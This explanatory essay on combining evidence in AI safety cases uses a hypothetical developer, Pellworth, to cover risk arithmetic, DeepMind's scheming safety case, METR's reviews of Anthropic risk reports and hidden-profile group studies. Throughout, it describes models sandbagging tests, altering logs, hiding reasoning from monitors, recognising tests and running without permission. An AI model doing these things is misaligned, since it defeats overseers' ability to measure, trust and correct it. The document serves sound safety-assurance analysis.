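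| Safeguards | Nobody can switch off the filters unnoticed. | Security | Customers may get answers that the filters blocked in testing. |
| Alignment | The logs of the model's actions are complete. | Security | The model may have disobeyed without leaving a trace. |
| Security | The model will not help an intruder or tamper with its own controls. | Alignment | Defences against people may not stop an attack from inside. |

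These assumptions form chains. The safeguards team tests its filters against the capability team's list, the capability team bases the list partly on its test scores, and the scores mean little if the model held back during testing. The head of safeguards therefore depends on the alignment team's transcripts, probably without knowing they exist.

The last two rows are circular. The alignment team trusts the logs because the security team protects them, while the security team trusts the model because the alignment team found nothing wrong in the logs. If the model has altered the logs, both teams are mistaken and neither will find out from the other. Barrett and colleagues warn of a similar circularity at developers whose AI systems help write the software that later monitors AI systems.

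Pellworth can avoid this circularity by using evidence that depends on neither assumption. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes one option, OpenAI's proposal to keep records of agents' activity in write-once storage. A model could not then edit existing log entries to hide something, although it might still keep an action from being logged.

### When every sub-claim must hold

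Pellworth's overall claim is true only if all four sub-claims are true. Suppose each team estimates the chance that its own sub-claim is false, and the estimates are 2% for capability, 3% for safeguards, 1% for alignment and 4% for security. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false is then between 4% and 10%.

To see why, picture 100 releases like this one. The capability sub-claim is false in two of them, safeguards in three, alignment in one and security in four. If no release has more than one false sub-claim, ten releases have a problem. If the errors overlap as much as possible, they all occur in the same four releases in which the security sub-claim is false. For sub-claims that are false with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

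max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one is false) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

(The upper limit is 1 if the sum is greater than that.) If the sub-claims are independent, so that learning that one is false doesn't change the chances for the others, the answer is exact:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.96) ≈ 0.097, or about 9.7%.

If the teams' errors are independent, the overall risk is close to the worst case, because two rare errors seldom coincide by chance. Adding the teams' figures is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the figures are small, and it never understates the risk.

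Pellworth can also use the sum to set a limit for each team. If it will tolerate a 5% chance that at least one sub-claim is false, it could allow security 2% and the other three teams 1% each. The overall chance then can't exceed 5%, however the errors are related. If each team only had to get just below 5%, the overall chance could reach almost 20%.

All this arithmetic fails if a team's figure depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. The capability team's 2% presupposes that the model did its best. Suppose the alignment team, having read the transcripts, would put the chance that the model held back at 20%, and that a model that held back is as likely as not to be able to help an expert. The chance that the capability sub-claim is false is then

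0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%.

The range for all four sub-claims rises from 4–10% to 11.6–19.6%. No team has made an arithmetic error, and the capability team's 2% would be correct if its assumption were true.

It is also unclear where such figures would come from. Barrett and colleagues tried weighing a developer's evidence by asking how much more likely each result was if the claim was true than if it was false. They decided against publishing numbers because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They add that when the potential harm is severe, safety engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing a system only from the outside. Pellworth's percentages are at best careful guesses, but they are still useful for checking whether the teams' stated confidence, taken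 together, is as high as the overall claim requires.

### When one layer is enough

The calculation is different when protections back each other up. Pellworth has one filter that checks customers' questions and another that checks the model's answers, so a dangerous request succeeds only if it gets past both.

Suppose each filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. Out of 100 such requests, ten get past the first filter and ten would get past the second. If these are the same ten, the second filter adds nothing and 10% of requests succeed. If they are entirely different, none succeed. For two layers that fail with probabilities a and b, the rule is:

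max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

If the filters fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Assuming independence is much more dangerous here than it was for the sub-claims, because the true chance could be as high as 10%.

Layers tend to fail together when they have a common cause of failure. Both of Pellworth's filters rely on the capability team's list, so a topic missing from the list gets past both. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests concern missing topics, and on the rest each filter fails independently about 8.2% of the time. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so its test report looks the same as before. But both filters fail on about 2.7% of requests (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082²), nearly three times the 1% expected if they were fully independent.

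Attackers make this worse because they look for wordings that get past both filters, and once one of them finds one, others can copy it. Pellworth should therefore try the same attacks on both filters and count how many get through the pair, since that number can't be worked out from two separate reports of a 90% success rate.

OpenAI also relies on several layers of safeguards. It depends more on monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) during training, and more on the model's alignment and the controls around it once people use the model. The company concluded from the Hugging Face breach that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

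A developer can also keep its safety layers independent. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work in training. If the graders could reward or punish that reasoning, the model might learn to leave out anything incriminating, and training would then make it harder for the monitors that read the reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

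### Google DeepMind's either/or argument

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth, the ability to escape its overseers' notice, at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used its tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The absence of either would be enough to support the safety claim.

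Barrett and five colleagues examined this case in a review dated April 2026. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read it separately to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument before criticising the other's work. The team also wrote its own description of the system, worked out ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three cases against relying on DeepMind's argument. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of people who write safety cases to look for confirmation. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

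The reviewers rejected the argument that it is enough to show that a model lacks either situational awareness or stealth. A model without situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that both abilities are missing. They also pointed out that the software around a model can partly supply both, for example by giving it details of its surroundings and by chaining harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. Such software would undermine both halves of the argument at once.

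They also disputed a premise behind the stealth requirement, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. This is a good counterexample to the premise because nobody had to hide anything, but it is weaker evidence about scheming because the release was an accident. The reviewers could use it partly because DeepMind's main claim was so broad. DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming.

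Much of the remaining criticism concerned what exactly DeepMind had declared safe. The case covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers described the deployed system as having eleven parts, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but DeepMind's tests covered only the language model at its centre. They found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that its layers of oversight would fail independently.

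The reviewers could not establish whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5. DeepMind's published summary of the model cites the safety case, but the company's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was only research, the reviewers held it to a standard it was never meant to meet. But if it informed the release, the people who approved the model relied on an argument that did not define the system or its use. Readers cannot tell which is true from the safety case alone, so a developer should state at the top of the document which decision it supports.

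The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, and noted that DeepMind had identified many of the defeaters itself. They regarded the gaps as typical of the field. But when a case has known defeaters, someone still needs to assess and accept the remaining risk, and the reviewers found no such assessment.

### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), the York researchers criticise AI safety cases more generally. They object that developers and AI safety researchers tend to write the case when a model is ready for deployment, and justify release by the failure to find anything wrong. In established industries, engineers work on the case from the start of development until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made during development, and the tests before it enters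 service are only part of the argument.

The researchers also found a published AI safety case that cited evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without an argument linking the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. The York researchers object to dividing the work into separate safety cases, such as one for early training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

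Some practices have changed since then. In September, OpenAI called for safety documentation before a training run continues. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company now also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, so its safety cases no longer begin at deployment. But The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. Starting safety cases earlier answers the complaint about timing, but it adds to the one about division unless someone connects the cases for different stages.

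A more fundamental reply is that the older methods may not work for advanced AI. Long, a doctoral student in York's own safety-assurance community, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that applying them soon raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent systems work. The York researchers concede part of this, since they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as uncertain as frontier models. These problems are a good reason to doubt that borrowing more from aviation would make AI safety cases as reliable as aviation's, but they don't justify omitting the argument that connects a claim to its evidence, since writing it down doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

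Pellworth has little choice about dividing the work, because its secrecy rules already keep the files apart. The York researchers divide the work in their example too. Their claim that a system does not lead to catastrophe has one branch for dangerous weapons knowledge and another for deceptive behaviour, each with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. All the branches remain part of one argument, so the objection is strongest against a developer that approves the parts separately and leaves nobody responsible for the whole.

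### How gaps arise between teams

An orphan assumption is one that a team relies on but no team has agreed to check. At Pellworth, the capability team leaves the model's motives to the alignment team, and the alignment team leaves test scores to the capability team. That division is sensible, but it means no team is responsible for checking the assumption that the model did its best on the tests. Listing every assumption and asking which team will sign for each one exposes the gap.

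Teams may also have tested different versions of the model. For example, the capability team might finish its tests in March, engineers might retrain the model in April so that it refuses fewer harmless questions, and the safeguards team might test the result in May. Both reports would use the same product name, but the retrained model may reveal knowledge that the March version's refusals concealed. Barrett and colleagues warn that evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next. The mismatch is almost impossible to find without any version numbers, but easy to find if each report gives an exact one.

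Teams can have different deployments in mind without knowing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* points out that deployment comes in many types and degrees, from access through a developer's servers to publication of the weights. At Pellworth, the capability team may have tested the model with no tools and the safeguards team may have attacked it through a chat window, while the sales team has promised customers they can connect it to their own software. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems built on it, so each team may have described a somewhat different product.

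Long explains this kind of gap in terms of the system boundary, the line between what the developer is assuring and the world around it. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks out of the argument, while one that is too wide makes the developer responsible for things it can't control. Each Pellworth team may have drawn a reasonable boundary for its own work, with the customer's software just outside it. Signs of such a gap include reports that use a term such as "the product" to mean different things, or a component that appears in the release plan but in no team's tests.

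Control Room, an OpenAI service that Raj describes, could help. It gives each research job its own identifier, checks that the job still has permission before the model produces more output, and can stop the job within 35 seconds. Every job that involves an agent must also have an approved safety case, so nobody should be able to start such a job unless a case covers it. This would catch a mismatch only if the case specified the model version and tools that the job uses.

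### One integrator or written interfaces

A developer can look for these gaps by appointing an integrator, one person or a small group who reads all the parts, or by requiring the teams to write down what they need from one another.

An integrator can notice connections that nobody thought to look for, such as the one between the biology score and the transcripts. Nobody at Pellworth is responsible for the claim that the four sub-claims cover every serious danger, and an integrator can take that on too. But nobody there is allowed to read everything, and few people could judge both a penetration test and a study of a model's internal computations. The teams may also check less carefully because they expect the integrator to catch their mistakes.

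With written interfaces, teams need less access to each other's evidence. Each team fills in a short form with the model version it tested, the deployment it had in mind, what it assumes about the other teams' work, and what would make its conclusion invalid. The team best placed to check each assumption must then confirm it, reject it or say that it can't tell. At Pellworth, the capability team would write "The model did its best on our biology test", and the alignment team would have to respond. Even the answer "We can't confirm this" would be enough to stop the company from relying on the score, and no one would have to open the transcripts.

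The forms cover only the assumptions that teams have noticed. If the capability team never considered that a model might hold back, the alignment team would not be asked about it. Filling in the forms also becomes routine, and a team that has confirmed the same assumption for six releases may confirm it again without checking.

Where secrecy prevents teams from sharing files, written interfaces are the better starting point because they don't depend on finding someone who is allowed to read everything. Pellworth should still appoint an integrator to read all the forms and whatever files the rules allow. The integrator would look for assumptions missing from the forms as well as those left unanswered, and would have the authority to send a form back before the release committee meets.

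## Reporting restricted evidence to the people who decide

The forms that Pellworth's teams fill in for one another let a team answer a question about a file without opening it, but the people who sign need more than that. Pellworth's chief executive has to decide how far to rely on nuclear results that the law forbids them to read. The chief executive is allowed to read the alignment team's transcripts, but would need years of training to judge them. In both cases, the chief executive needs a substitute for reading and understanding the evidence.

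| Option | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the signatory to read the file | Vetting, and a signatory who may not discuss what they read | The signatory reads the file without being able to judge it. |
| Send a cleared deputy | Finding someone with both the clearance and the expertise | The deputy says "no problem", and nobody can question the answer. |
| Redact the report | Deciding, passage by passage, what to remove | The missing text would have changed the reader's verdict. |
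| Accept an attestation, a signed statement that someone has checked the claim | Very little | The signer is honest but mistaken, or has checked less than the reader assumes. |
| Give an outside reviewer fuller access | Weeks of staff time and some risk of a leak | The reviewer sees what the company selects, and may report after the decision. |

### Clearance and deputies

Clearance lets people read restricted evidence legally but doesn't help them understand it. Even if Pellworth's chief executive were cleared to read the nuclear results, they would need a weapons specialist to assess them. The chief executive also couldn't share the results with the release committee, so the four heads would still vote without knowing what the results were.

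A deputy with the right clearance and training can read the restricted evidence and advise the chief executive. But if the chief executive just asks "Is it all right?" and the deputy says yes, the deputy has in effect made the decision without being accountable for it. The chief executive would learn more by asking what the results would have looked like if the model were dangerous, and what the testers did not try. A deputy can often answer these questions without revealing anything secret.

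Companies also set their own access levels. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold its regular clearance. Before that, all of those staff were entitled to the full text. Anthropic says that some information may be material to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share that widely, especially as the company grows.

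The policy doesn't specify who the 200 readers should be. One reader who knew both biology testing and alignment would be more likely than 200 readers from the same department to catch Pellworth's mistake.

### What a developer learns from classified nuclear tests

In April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

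Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that after a year of tests, the NNSA had drawn up a list of indicators that help to tell harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts, both concerning and benign, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency's staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

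A developer learns from an exchange like this which conversations to worry about, but not why. It can copy the specialists' judgement on cases like those in the test, but has little basis for judging new kinds of questions.

The headline accuracy figure also needs context. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the classifier's accuracy as 96% and notes that it could flag innocent conversations. Suppose it misclassifies 4% of both harmful and harmless conversations, and that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million nuclear conversations, it would catch 96 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 40,000 harmless ones. A signatory who hears only "96%" cannot tell whether staff could handle that many false alarms. Anthropic has since used the classifier on real traffic and reports that early data suggest it works well there,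 which is more useful to a signatory than the test score.

Artificial examples could help with other restricted files too. Pellworth's alignment team could write an invented transcript in which a model behaves as theirs did, but leave out how the company trains its models. The capability team could then consider whether such behaviour might have lowered the biology score. Because an invented example contains only what its writer thought important, it is more useful for raising a question than for settling it.

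### Redactions and when they matter

A redaction is material if the missing text could change a competent reader's verdict. Removing an employee's name from a test report is rarely material, while removing the number of failed tests almost always is.

Anthropic's policy applies a similar test to a whole Risk Report, which counts as significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust may make that finding. Members of the public can't, because they haven't read the removed text and so don't know whether it matters.

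Readers of the public version can see where text has been removed, because Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. For example, the contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one appendix as "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader can ask who has read it. For its April 2026 report, Anthropic gave the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to technical staff more broadly. It also planned to give the text to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

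Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the August 2026 report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and the model began it by stating its conflict of interest.

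A model can compare far more files than any employee has time to read, so it might well connect Pellworth's transcripts with the biology score. But those transcripts suggest that Pellworth's model sometimes underperforms on purpose, so Pellworth could hardly rely on that model to report it. An older model would be safer, if the secrecy rules allowed it to read both files.

### When outside review is mandatory

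Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report both is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

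The Trust can still request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

The condition about research ability is hard to justify when the danger comes from other abilities. Pellworth's most important redactions concern biology, and its model could be dangerous in that field even if it couldn't replace a single engineer. Under Anthropic's rule, Pellworth could then redact the whole biology section without having to show it to an outsider. Requiring outside review whenever the redactions are material would cover this case.

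The timing of external review limits how much it can help the people who sign. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later, but the review could still come after the executives' decision.

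Anthropic allows a report to be divided among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one outsider reads each section, but this also has a drawback. For Pellworth, one reviewer could get the biology score and another the transcripts, and the reviewers would then have the same blind spot as the company.

### What METR saw and could not check

METR has reviewed several Anthropic reports under confidentiality. The current rule would not have required any of these reviews, because Anthropic did not consider the models capable of automating its research.

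The first report concerned sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. METR had read the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it and sample data from alignment tests, and had asked Anthropic staff further questions.

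METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training. If Pellworth's outside evaluator had asked for the same assurance, the alignment team would have had to mention its transcripts.

In one of its answers, Anthropic at first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't suggest that the first answer was dishonest. The example shows why a signatory should ask what the person who signed a claim did to check it, as well as whether it is true.

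METR had limited means of checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also knew Anthropic's redacted estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models, but could not verify them. These estimates were among the few redactions that METR considered material.

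METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR examined all five redactions and found that disclosing them would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could safely release part of one. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions mattered more. For example, the company had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR considered the published information about the scan seriously incomplete, but reduced its objection to a minor one after learning more. It also learned that the scan had failed for 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

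In another answer, Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably performed worse than the report indicated. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

Anthropic had never put any of this information in the report, so none of it was redacted. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it. A signatory who asks only whether the redactions are material could therefore miss the most important evidence.

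METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about what the tests could show. In 2025, METR thought that Opus 4 might act on bad aims without stating them in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. In 2026, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. The model might recognise artificial tests, and METR knew of milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that the people who approved the release did not have.

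A further review examined whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR explains in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that five had first given answers that implied a higher risk. After Anthropic contacted them, it counted all five as answering no, though one had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it considered the survey weak evidence. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

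Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it, and METR reworded only one minor objection for confidentiality. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but developers give it access to models and credit to run them. A reviewer that depends on a company for access has some reason to avoid offending it, even if the company cannot veto publication.

### Evaluators with more independence

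METR obtained better terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, and had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

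METR disclosed what it had conceded in return. Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, and could have METR remove or anonymise its non-public information. METR marked a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, in part because its work depends on good relations with developers. METR's statement that it noted every important redaction is itself an attestation that readers cannot check.

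In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. OpenAI has given its four outside assessors access to its laboratories, although it linked this access to the White House accord. Anthropic had already had an embedded red team, a group that looks for weaknesses by acting as an attacker, and METR's report draws on that team's exercise.

Before the release committee meets, an evaluator inside the company can ask for the original when a summary seems too neat. Whether this helps the signatories depends on when they receive the evaluator's findings. Because OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, someone still has to combine their findings.

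### Three reports of no concern

A combination of honest reports can mislead a signatory even if each is accurate. Suppose that Pellworth's signatories start with a 2% probability that the model is unsafe. Three teams each find something slightly worrying, which is three times as likely to turn up if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio:

L = P(evidence | unsafe) ÷ P(evidence | safe)

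To update a probability, a team converts it to odds and multiplies by the ratio. A probability of 2% equals odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by a ratio of three gives odds of 3 to 49, or a probability of 3/52, about 5.8%. If Pellworth asks teams to report a concern at 10%, each team will correctly report none.

Now suppose the findings are conditionally independent. This means that if someone already knew whether the model was safe, learning about one finding would not help them predict the others. The signatories can then multiply all three ratios:

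(1/49) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/49

| Findings taken into account | Odds that the model is unsafe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 3 to 49 | 5.8% |
| Two | 9 to 49 | 15.5% |
| Three | 27 to 49 | 35.5% |

The probability that the model is unsafe is about 36%, and any two teams could have raised the alarm by sharing their evidence. Averaging the teams' estimates would not reveal the higher risk, because all three estimates are 5.8%.

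A report of "no concern" leaves out even more. With these numbers, a team's probability stays below 10% as long as its likelihood ratio is less than 49/9, or about 5.4. The chair could therefore hear "no concern" from all three teams when the combined probability is almost 77%, if each ratio is just under that limit, or when it is below 2%, if the teams found reassuring evidence.

Anthropic's survey had a similar problem. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought there was a 1% chance the model met the threshold gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 40%.

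Pellworth could lower the alarm level for each team. To guarantee that three independent findings, each below the alarm level, stay below 10% when combined, it would have to set the level at about 3.5%. But then a finding less than twice as likely in an unsafe model as in a safe one could trigger an alarm, and the committee might start to ignore alarms. It would be better for the teams to report how strong their evidence is, even when it falls below the alarm level.

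### Counting one source three times

Multiplying the ratios is a mistake if the teams all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the outside evaluator sends Pellworth one worrying observation, and three teams mention it in their reports. The correct probability is 5.8%, because there is only one observation. A chair who treats the reports as independent gets 36% and may delay a model for no good reason.

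The same mistake can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the signatories start with a 20% probability that the model is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4, and a good test result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Counting the result once lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to 1/13, or about 7.7%, while counting it three times lowers the probability to 1/109, or about 0.9%.

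Pellworth's low biology score could easily appear in three reports. The capability team would report it as a test result, the safeguards team would cite it as a reason why a broken filter would do little harm, and the security team would use it to argue that a thief would gain little from the weights. The chair would see reassurance from three teams, all based on a single test on which the model may not have tried.

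Sources can also overlap in part. The general rule is to ask what each finding adds once the earlier ones are known:

combined ratio = L₁ × L₂ (given the first finding) × L₃ (given the first two)

If the second report only repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and it leaves the probability unchanged. If the first finding has a ratio of 3, and the second and third add factors of 2 and 1.5, the combined ratio is 9, which raises a probability of 2% to about 15.5%. Findings can also strengthen or undermine one another when combined, as the evidence about Charles did when Alice and Bob shared it. The teams' separate ratios are therefore not enough, and someone also has to know where each finding came from.

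### What a summary must carry

A summary has to give the signatories enough information to avoid both errors without revealing what the team must keep secret. For Pellworth's transcripts, the alignment team could write the following.

| What to state | The alignment team's entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model did its best on the biology test. | Readers apply the evidence to the wrong question. |
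| Direction and strength | Against the claim. We think this behaviour is about four times as likely if the model held back. | A worrying finding below the alarm level disappears. |
| Sources | Transcripts from our own tests. As far as we know, no other team's report uses them. | The chair counts one source several times. |
| Scope | The April version of the model, without tools, on general reasoning tasks | Readers apply the result to another version or use. |
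| Untested assumptions | The model behaves the same way on biology questions. | A gap in the argument looks like an established fact. |
| Who has seen the originals | Three members of the alignment team and nobody else | Readers assume that someone independent has checked. |

The head of capability could read every entry without learning how Pellworth trains its models. They would also have good reason to stop relying on the biology score until someone had tested the assumption about biology questions. The summary can't provide the full disclosure described in Lackey's second condition, but it would reveal the conflict that makes Pellworth fail that condition.

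The strength entry should describe what the new evidence adds and leave out the team's final probability. A team that reports 5.8% might have started at 2% and found evidence with a ratio of 3, or started at 4% and found evidence with one of about 1.5. Nobody can combine the figures correctly without knowing which. Precise ratios will often be guesswork, so Pellworth could let teams choose from a few agreed ranges, such as "up to twice as likely" or "two to five times as likely".

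A summary of restricted evidence should cover scope and assumptions as carefully as the result. The Next Web reports that Anthropic processed 133 million contractor chats over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off. This gap led the company to take a less favourable view of an assessment it had made in February. A summary that stated which traffic the filters covered, and whether anyone had checked, would have given a signatory a reason to ask about contractors.

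Someone outside the team should compare the summary with the originals wherever the rules allow. METR noticed the problem with Anthropic's survey because it had details of the employees' answers as well as the published conclusion. If nobody else may see the originals, the team should say so in the last entry. If the team may not even say whether the evidence supports the claim, the committee should treat the claim as unverified.

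## What groups overlook when members hold different facts

In its summary for the other heads, the alignment team explains why the biology score may be unreliable. The explanation helps only if somebody raises it at the release committee's meeting and the others give it enough weight. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of meeting since the 1980s and find that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know.

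The standard method is the hidden-profile experiment. The experimenter gives some facts to every member of a group and each of the other facts to only one member. The shared facts favour a poor option, and the members can identify the best option only by combining what each of them alone knows.

Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four equally strong facts favour B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore has four reasons for B and three for A. They would all vote for B, but if they told one another everything they knew, they would each have seven reasons for A and four for B.

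### Choosing a student president

The method comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). Students at Miami University met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Each profile contained 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the remaining facts were neutral.

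In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones. In some of these groups, every member's profiles favoured B. In the rest, two members' profiles favoured B and two members' favoured C, because Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out more facts. The members of each group together had the complete profiles, and the experimenters warned everyone that the others might have information they lacked.

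| What the members read | Groups | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A | Groups that chose B | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | 18 | 67% | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Partial profiles favouring B | 21 | 25% | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Partial profiles, half favouring B and half C | 17 | 21% | 12% | 53% | 35% |

Overall, 83% of the fully informed groups chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with divided facts. Discussion did almost nothing to make up for the missing information, and disagreement did not bring the expected benefit. Only seven groups with divided facts chose A, and each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

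After the discussion, members of groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points. They didn't remember significantly more of its bad points, which their colleagues could have told them about.

### What later studies found

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years in a meta-analysis, which Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) summarise in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions (r = 0.56). The share of the discussion spent on those facts was more weakly correlated with decision quality (r = 0.25). The two measures account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality, based on the squared correlations. A committee should therefore worry more about whether every team's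 facts come up than about how long it discusses them.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that the same meta-analysis found groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information.

An earlier meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, covered 72 studies and 4,795 groups. Performance correlated more strongly with sharing facts that only one member had (0.50) than with talking openly about the work in general (0.32). A meeting in which everyone speaks may therefore still miss important facts that only one member has. Teams tended to share more when their members were similar or could have reached the right answer alone, and less when their members were specialists, who have the most to gain from sharing.

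### Why the unshared facts stay out

The simplest explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If k members know a fact and each independently has a probability p of mentioning it, then

P(the group hears it) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know (p = 0.3), a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up about 76% of the time. In a group of eight, a fact that everyone knows comes up 94% of the time, but a fact that one member knows still comes up only 30% of the time. In practice, larger groups tend to talk longer and spend a larger share of the discussion on common facts. At Pellworth, all four heads have read the conclusion that the model did badly at biology, but only one has read the transcripts that undermine it.

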